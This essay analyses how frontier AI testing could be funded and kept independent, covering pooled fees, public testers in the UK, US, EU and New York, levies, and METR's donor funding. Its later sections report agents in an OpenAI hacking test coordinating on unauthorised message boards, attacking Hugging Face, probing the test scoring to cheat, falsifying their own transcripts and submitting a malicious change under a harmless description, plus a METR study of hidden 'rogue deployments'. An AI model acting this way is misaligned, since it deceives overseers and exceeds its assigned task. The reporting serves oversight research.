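If testers rotate, a developer can work out who comes next and time a release to get the one it prefers. Random assignment prevents this. But both methods work badly for the deepest audits, because AAL-3 needs a lead auditor who stays for several years and learns how the company operates. The clearinghouse could assign that auditor once, for a fixed term that the developer cannot change.

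Testers also need detailed publication rights, not just permission to publish. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest three tiers: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want the tiers settled before the first sensitive result, because officials tend to widen secrecy when its limits are undefined. A tester could then publish a poor rating without revealing how to carry out an attack.

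### Few testers and few clients

These safeguards work best when there are many testers and many developers. Frontier AI has few of either, and even fewer testers are qualified for specialised work such as biology. Suppose only three testers can audit the 24 models in the example, so each does eight audits a year.

In that case pooling weakens the financial pressure but doesn't remove it. One developer's four audits are worth $2.4 million a year. A tester hired directly by the developer would lose all of that if the developer dropped it after a harsh report. If the developer leaves a pool of three testers, they share the loss, and the one that wrote the report loses $800,000 a year. In a pool of ten, it would lose $240,000. If the fee were compulsory, the developer couldn't withdraw the money.

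The small number of clients also limits the benefit. Each of the six developers still supplies about 17% of the pool, and auditors in other industries are commonly considered dependent on a client once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

Random assignment has a similar weakness. With three testers, a given tester has an 80% chance of drawing at least one of a developer's four models in a year, compared with 34% if there were ten. The testers and the company's staff will get to know each other either way. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the number of eligible testers further. If one of the three has a tie to the developer, two remain, and if two have ties, the developer knows which tester it will get. A developer could even disqualify a strict tester by hiring it for other work, unless accreditation rules barred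 testers from accepting.

Repeat checks require a second qualified team, and repeating a fifth of the 24 audits would add about five more. With only three testers, each would regularly check the others' work, knowing that they would later check its own. A government institute could do the repeat checks instead.

Disagreement between the two teams would also be hard to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as tests expand from single models to systems of several agents. Even in a simple test, chance alone can give two honest testers different scores. The second team would therefore have to examine the first team's methods and transcripts as well as its score.

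Limits on changing employers may do the most harm in a small field. Nguyen said on the podcast that AI companies hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are no credible ones. A two-year ban on joining a tested company would remove the temptation to be lenient in hope of a job there, but it might also drive away people who want the option of working at one. For people moving the other way, Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. They also suggest training university researchers as part-time auditors, which would add auditors without recruiting from the companies.

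A shortage of testers can also weaken a legal duty. Developers that sign the EU's code must have outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. Stricter accreditation would improve the average tester but, at first, make it easier for developers to use the shortage as an excuse.

### What an opt-in fee leaves undone

The clearinghouse can assign testers only to developers that join, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to do so. The scheme could therefore end up examining mainly the most careful companies.

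Supporters of the scheme could reply that staying out would look suspicious. A report is more believable when the developer didn't choose the tester, so a developer with a safe model should want one, and customers would start to wonder whether other developers' models are safe. This pressure works only if customers care enough to act on their doubts. Governments could help by buying AI services only from developers in the scheme, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits for government purchases. But some frontier developers sell nothing to governments, and Safe Superintelligence has not made selling products a priority.

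An opt-in fee also lets the companies regain some control over how much they pay. If the clearinghouse asks for $2.4 million and four of the six developers say they will join only at $1.2 million, it has to lower the fee or lose most of its funding. A developer could join for its routine models and leave before a risky one. The multi-year agreements that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend would stop a developer from leaving at a convenient moment, but signing one would still be voluntary.

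Making the fee compulsory would solve both problems, but it would take a law. After the November midterm elections, the libertarian Cato Institute noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) still listed support for independent evaluation among ideas that people had "floated".

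The opt-in version might be easier to defend in court. Another Cato Institute analysis points out that making rules, auditing and punishing firms raise different constitutional questions, which proposals for an AI version of FINRA often treat as one. A clearinghouse that assigns auditors to willing companies does much less than a body that can keep a model off the market. The clearinghouse would still need a fair procedure for withdrawing accreditation, since losing it could put an audit firm out of business.

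The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. A clearinghouse that opened a year later would have to persuade them to replace the auditors they had chosen, who would already know their systems, with unfamiliar ones.

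## The case for testing paid for by governments

A compulsory fee would need a law, and legislators willing to pass one could also have the state test models itself or use taxes to pay others to test them. Supporters of public testing point out that if a model helps someone spread a disease, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the company that built it, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product. These supporters argue that voters and their elected representatives should decide how much of that risk to accept, and that the evidence should also come from someone who answers to the public.

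In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where the companies largely police themselves. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the AP that decisions of this kind "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

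Governments also have secret information about weapons and hostile states that private testers don't, and only a government can force a developer to hand over a model or keep it off the market. The cost is small by the standards of public spending. UK AISI's £66 million a year is just under £1 per person in the UK.

So far, though, no public tester combines a large budget, a guaranteed right to test models before release, and protection from political pressure.

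### An aviation regulator for AI

The best-known proposal for a public agency is in Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei argued that these laws were no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could endanger banks, infrastructure and national security. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

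Amodei's proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing would have to be tested for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that Hassabis's standards body would start with voluntary reviews, whereas Amodei wants the government to have this power from the first day.

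Amodei leaves open whether the agency itself would do the testing or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. His plan therefore gives the government the final decision without requiring taxpayers to fund the tests.

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside the essay, and the framework gives more detail on funding. Within six months of the law's passage, large developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. Government money or a pooled fund would keep evaluators from depending on any one developer. Agencies could rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random. Meanwhile, the government would build its own testing capacity, which could eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

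The framework also offers several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue a developer instead of punishing it directly. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could seek a quick review in court. Anthropic has its own reasons to want such limits. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

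One of these limits would be much weaker if the agency did the testing. The listed violations include a finding by the independent evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. If the agency is also the evaluator, its own assessment is enough to start a case against the developer. A government could avoid this by keeping its testers separate from the officials who decide what happens to a model.

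### The UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI is the fullest example of a tester funded by taxes. It has more than 100 technical staff and at least twice as many people as METR. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question in April 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the institute's role is to build an evidence base for government decisions. By then it had tested more than 30 models from leading companies. It also suggests improvements to the safeguards it tests.

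The institute has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. It shares these computers with other researchers, and the figure is their value, not an annual budget. They can run models that anyone may download, as well as the software that reads transcripts. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on computers they control, so the institute has to use those models through the companies' own systems.

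Public funding has helped the institute publish in unusual detail. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview give the number of successful attempts and the token limits, and include results that showed the limits of its own tests. The institute also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, so other testers don't have to build their own. A company that paid for a test would have little reason to share the tools with its competitors.

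UK AISI's weakness is that developers take part by choice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September that the institute "has no statutory power" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). A developer that disliked one report could legally give the institute less time with its next model. Although UK AISI doesn't need the companies' fees, it needs their cooperation, much as METR does.

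### What British MPs want to change

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The MPs warn that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe.

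Another of the ten gaps is the lack of independent verification. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Independent evaluators are not guaranteed the access they need to check those judgments.

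The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament that would divide the work between three bodies:

- Ministers would decide which risks society should accept.
- UK AISI would supply the technical evidence.
- A new regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training and delay or prohibit a release.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A major change to a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

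This division solves the problem in the Anthropic framework, since UK AISI would report on a model without deciding whether it can be released. It may also protect the institute's relations with the companies. Company engineers are likely to speak more freely to researchers than to an inspector who can stop a launch, although they would know that the inspector reads the researchers' reports.

A regulator with the power to require verification would still have to decide who pays for it. It could send the work to UK AISI, which would need a larger budget, or order the developer to hire a private verifier, which would bring back the incentive to be lenient.

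The government's own plans were still milder at the end of November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered the institute's expertise to help evaluate their models independently. He wants countries to agree on a set of safeguards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that one of them would let independent experts check how developers manage risk, and that he is also opening the institute's expertise to other countries.

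### CAISI and the June executive order

The American centre has wider duties and far less money. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. In the example with six developers releasing 24 models a year, that would be about $417,000 per model, enough to pay for two of the illustrative hacking tests on each if none of the money went to salaries.

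The centre started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed in June 2025. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) quotes the new mandate, which made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Besides testing models for security risks, the centre would represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* (Investing News Network) reports that it would also evaluate foreign models and look for hidden backdoors in them.

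An agency that promotes an industry has a reason to go easy on it. The FAA was once responsible for both promoting air travel and policing the airlines. Congress removed the first duty in 1996, after a fatal crash led critics to question whether the agency could do both.

Even so, CAISI has had good access to models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Meta was not among the five. Tom's Hardware reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It is hard to judge from that number how thorough the evaluations were.

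President Trump then gave the most sensitive testing to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop secret benchmarks for hacking ability. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, though it is formally voluntary. A model that crosses the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before even selected partners, such as critical infrastructure operators, can use it.

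A White House official told Stanciuc (2026) that the US testing framework was ready by its early August deadline (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework covers only hacking, so checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would require a different test.

There is a good reason for secrecy, since a public benchmark would show attackers which methods work. But voters can't judge a threshold they aren't allowed to see, so secrecy also removes most of the accountability that makes government-funded testing attractive.

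*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a related objection, that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for one government sponsor. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

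Governments can pay for testing without employing the testers, as Liu proposes. This arrangement would also make the testers more independent of the White House, but only slightly, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres and could give the next contract to someone else.

### New York's testing programme

States can pay for testing too. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched an AI testing programme run by New York State. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes it as the first state-run programme of its kind in the country. A new centre at Binghamton University will lead the work, and more than 80 scientists will contribute. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders.

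New York has computing and scientists, but its programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. From January 2027 the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, which will give the scientists more to examine. They still won't have access to the unreleased or helpful-only versions of models that capability testers need.

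The scientists could still do useful work by testing downloadable models on Empire AI's machines at a scale few universities can afford, and by checking whether a developer's published results hold up on the public version of its model. To test closed models, they would have to buy access or accept free credits from the developer. They would also discover any danger in a released model only after the public had access to it, too late to inform the decision to release it.

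### The European Union's legal powers

The EU has the right of access that British MPs are asking for. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the law. The Office can also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

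The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, who must have no ties to AI developers. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or by other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same penalty applies to a developer that doesn't comply when the Commission tells it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers.

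For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, a much stronger reason to cooperate than Illinois's $1 million fine for a first violation. But this is a power to investigate. The Commission doesn't test every model before release, and a developer can release one without waiting for the Commission's opinion.

The code of practice covers routine testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories promise evaluation teams enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The code also says that at least 20 business days is adequate for most tests, in line with the AEF-1 standard.

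Once a model is on the market, signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to:

- its most capable version
- its chains of thought, meaning the reasoning a model writes out before it answers
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

Free access would remove the largest computing cost from evaluators' budgets, but the code doesn't specify how much computing is enough. A developer could call 2.5 million tokens per run adequate when a dangerous ability appears only at 50 million. The AI Office can question that choice, but only if its staff know enough about elicitation to notice it.

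Someone also has to pay the evaluators' salaries. Founders Pledge's list for donors includes Apart Research's project for the AI Office, so even a regulator that can impose fines of hundreds of millions may rely on charity for part of its technical work.

### Political pressure on public testers

Events at CAISI in 2026 show how a government can put pressure on its own testers. In April the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

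The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The report relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics told the news agency that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

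Nobody has shown that political pressure changed a test result, but outsiders have no way to find out while the centre publishes nothing. A tester that regularly publishes its methods and transcripts is much harder to influence quietly, because outsiders could notice a missing report or a sudden change of method.

Political pressure could help or hurt a company, as it could with a federal clearinghouse. After June's export controls and the removal of Burns, many readers would be suspicious of even a fair report on Anthropic from a centre under White House direction.

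The White House poses less of a direct threat to British testers, but most of the models they test are American. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* (2026) warned that the UK could lose access to critical technology at the whim of its partners, citing recent American restrictions on some AI models. A decision in Washington could end UK AISI's access even if it had a full budget and the developer was cooperative.

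The British government also has commercial interests. *Guardrails for growth* describes AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, as a possible export industry for the UK. That gives ministers a reason to protect the institute's reputation for rigour, but also to avoid antagonising the companies whose models make its work valuable.

CAISI had no permanent legal standing when it signed its agreements in May, so the administration could change its name, mission and reporting lines without asking Congress. A statute would help because it could fix the centre's mission, require it to publish summaries of its results, and let staff tell Congress if anyone tried to change a finding. It could do less to protect the director, since the president's power to dismiss agency heads is a constitutional question that Congress can't settle alone.

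Having testers in several countries is another protection. If CAISI and UK AISI tested the same model and only one reported a serious danger, neither government could easily suppress the result. This requires developers to give both institutes similar access at about the same time.

### Pay, hiring and budgets

Public testers compete with AI companies for staff. The general federal pay scale in the United States stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and AI companies can offer researchers much more, including shares that may rise in value. Burns moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to run CAISI, then lost the post within a week. Anyone considering a similar move now faces that risk as well as lower pay.

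Governments can offer some researchers what they want, which is to work on secret material or influence public policy, and UK AISI has built a large technical team on public salaries. *Guardrails for growth* nevertheless names access to talent as one of the two things the institute's work depends on, along with the companies' voluntary cooperation.

An agency that can't hire enough experts may end up relying on the industry's. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out much of its certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency with the FAA's powers but too few engineers could likewise approve tests that developers had designed and run, while remaining responsible for the decision.

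Another problem is that legislatures set budgets long before agencies spend the money. A House draft bill from June 2026 would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Axios reported. CAISI's duties would have included independently evaluating models' capabilities and developers' safety claims, according to the Cato Institute.

Ten times the present budget would be a great improvement, enough to cover the $96 million of computing in the example with six developers and leave $4 million for staff. But the amount would stay the same for three years. If the cost of testing the newest models tripled each year, which is the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, $100 million would buy only a ninth as many tests in 2029 as in 2027. That growth rate is very uncertain, and free access from developers would make it matter less, but a fixed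 sum is still a poor match for a cost that could change this quickly.

Annual funding also gives legislators and presidents a way to punish a tester. By November the centre was still operating on $10 million. A director who needed Congress to renew a tenfold increase might hesitate to publish a report that powerful members would dislike.

### A levy as a middle course

Taxpayers may also ask why they should pay to test the products of some of the world's richest companies. A levy on frontier developers would make those companies pay instead. Kalkar and colleagues want the money to go to independent evaluators, but it could also fund an institute like UK AISI.

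The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model, already works partly in this way. Much of its money comes from taxes on airline tickets, freight and fuel, which go into a trust fund, and Congress decides how much the agency may spend. American drug companies likewise pay fees towards the review of their own products.

A levy based on revenue would grow with the industry, so the testing agency's income would be more likely to keep up with its costs. No developer could stop paying after a bad report. The levy should not depend on how many models the agency approves or how quickly it approves them, because that would give the agency a reason to please the developers it tests.

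Developers might still gain some influence. Companies that pay for an agency tend to expect a say in how it works, and they could lobby to lower the rate whenever the law came up for renewal. A long authorisation would give them fewer chances to do so.

The hardest choice is whether the agency should be able to spend the levy without an annual vote. If it could, neither the companies nor a hostile Congress could easily cut off its money, but legislators would have less control over a body with power over a major industry. A compromise would guarantee five years of funding for a basic programme of tests and leave any expansion to the annual budget. This would protect the agency's funding, but the president could still replace its director.

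## The case for testers who take no money from the companies they test

An evaluator can refuse developers' fees and rely on donations without waiting for a levy or a new law. Supporters of this approach think such an evaluator has less to lose from a harsh report and can work on questions that no developer would pay it to study.

A company that funds a test may get to see the problems in advance and keep its funding secret for a time, as happened with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had supported it under an agreement that prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the support until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. The model scored 25.2%, while earlier models had solved no more than 2% of the problems. OpenAI had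 already seen many of the problems and solutions, and only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. According to a post that The Decoder cites, the mathematicians who helped write the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

None of this shows that the score was wrong. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI had reported it accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems it had held back. Earlier disclosure would have prevented much of the trouble, so the case for refusing company money altogether depends on the stronger claim that even a disclosed fee gives the evaluator a reason to please the company.

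### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR is the best-known evaluator that refuses fees from the companies it tests. Its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier systems. Its *Why donate?* adds that METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR's rule on donations from AI companies' employees used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wrote that METR was open to these donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule is sensible, because these employees often own shares in the companies METR tests.

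METR does take money from governments. UK AISI supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR also accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR argues that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. In a post, Barnes lists free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives and notes that several companies provide it even when METR isn't evaluating a particular model.

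Accepting free tokens but not cash is easiest to defend when METR uses the tokens for evaluations. It has to use the developer's model anyway, and if it paid the normal price, donors' money would become the developer's revenue. Tokens also can't pay salaries, so METR could keep its staff if a developer stopped providing free tokens. The distinction between tokens and cash is weaker for everyday engineering, where free tokens replace something METR would otherwise have to buy and are worth almost as much to it as cash.

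### METR's money and donors

METR's $13.6 million of contributions in 2024 came from several sources. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile for grant-makers, says that no source provided half or more of the money. The profile dates the same revenue to 2025 and gives an operating budget of $8.2 million. According to METR's *Updates*, the roughly $71 million of commitments it announced in August 2026 is for work such as testing how far models can act on their own, investigating incidents and tracking whether AI systems are speeding up AI development.

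METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a project with METR and RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

METR also names these supporters, without giving amounts:

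- *Foundations:* the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and Expa.org
- *Pooled funds and advisers:* Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- *Individuals:* David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman and people from the trading firm Jane Street.

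Donations can pay for work that no single company would commission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. Each company might have paid for a study of its own agents, but had little reason to pay for one of its competitors'. METR also gives away Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses.

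### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR charged nothing for its inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a hacking test. But it needed OpenAI's data, staff, offices and computing, so refusing a fee made it only partly independent of the company.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data, and on 15 and 16 August to fill the gaps they had found in it.

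METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. These excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the further damage the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

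On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. With the overlap removed, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts to see how complete the set was, and estimated that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

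This was good access for a few days' work, but METR had asked for more. On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, it published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thought a thorough inquiry would need:

| Proposed access | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
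| Complete transcripts or test environments | Most of the relevant transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | None; the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

The other 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated this model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

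OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR concluded that about 1,200 of them communicated on the message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents that joined recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. Agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

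The findings must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, so the inquiry was not a whitewash. But it examined only the agents' conduct, and examining the company's conduct would have been more embarrassing for OpenAI.

### What METR could publish

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

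METR kept the right to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention. The top of the report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the removals METR noted. A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that the cuts did little damage. If the cuts had been serious, METR could have told readers that something was missing, but not what it was.

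OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR says in a footnote that it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

That footnote is the best evidence that refusing a fee does not remove all pressure on a tester. METR was not being paid, yet it still considered how its wording might affect the companies' willingness to cooperate. Its reason was partly public-spirited, since softening the wording of one inquiry may be better than having companies refuse the next. But a paid verifier could use the same argument to excuse a soft report.

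A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could bring in outside experts such as METR.

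METR has since won better terms from Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications. It can demand the removal of only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

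Refusing fees doesn't guarantee such terms. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. SecureBio, also a non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. METR's reputation may have helped it more than its funding did.

### What free credits do to independence

METR used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, equal to about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024, so it could have paid for them itself. METR would then have avoided accepting a gift, but OpenAI would still have controlled how METR could use the model.

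For example, OpenAI at first limited the investigators to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. Investigators usually need to go through the evidence many times with different questions, so OpenAI could have hampered this inquiry by keeping the limit low, even if it shared every transcript.

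OpenAI also had to switch off filters that had interfered with the analysis because transcripts of a hacking attack look like an attempt at hacking. A company that runs a model can normally see what its users send to it, so in principle OpenAI could have tracked which leads the investigators were pursuing, although METR doesn't report that it did.

The choice of model worries me more than the $400,000. Stan pointed out that the inquiry used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. According to METR's own account, the model that read the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had carried out the attack.

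The investigators couldn't read everything, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for patterns and pick out passages for them. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large part of the data behind an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacking agent had approval from other agents on the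 message board.

METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. To address these problems, METR checked samples by hand and improved its instructions to the analysis agents. It says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. In its report, METR also gives the value of the credits, names the model and describes the errors, so readers can lower their confidence accordingly.

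I find this answer reasonable for an urgent first inquiry. A later inquiry could improve on it by having another developer's model read some of the same transcripts. At five million tokens each, a random tenth of the transcripts would contain 650 million tokens, and reading them once at $5 per million would cost about $3,250. People could then examine the cases where the two models disagreed. If OpenAI refused to send raw chains of thought to a competitor's computers, the investigators could run a downloadable model on a machine in OpenAI's offices.

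### Donors' views and investments

Donors also have opinions about AI. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* identifies Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as METR supporters with close links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and time. Many of its members consider AI a serious threat to humanity. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) names the presidential adviser David Sacks among METR's critics.

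Critics make the serious argument that an evaluator whose donors fear AI may write an alarming report to keep its grants, just as a paid verifier may write a lenient one to keep a client. If METR reported for five years that frontier models posed little danger, some donors would probably move their money to another cause. Donors might also choose which evaluators to support based on the evaluators' existing views, in which case funding could influence what gets reported without anyone changing a finding.

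METR's published work doesn't seem designed to frighten people. Its study of internal agents found that the agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment, and METR said it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Its randomised trial found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that someone expecting rapid AI progress would be unlikely to want. These examples are evidence against crude bias, but donors' preferences could still affect which questions METR studies.

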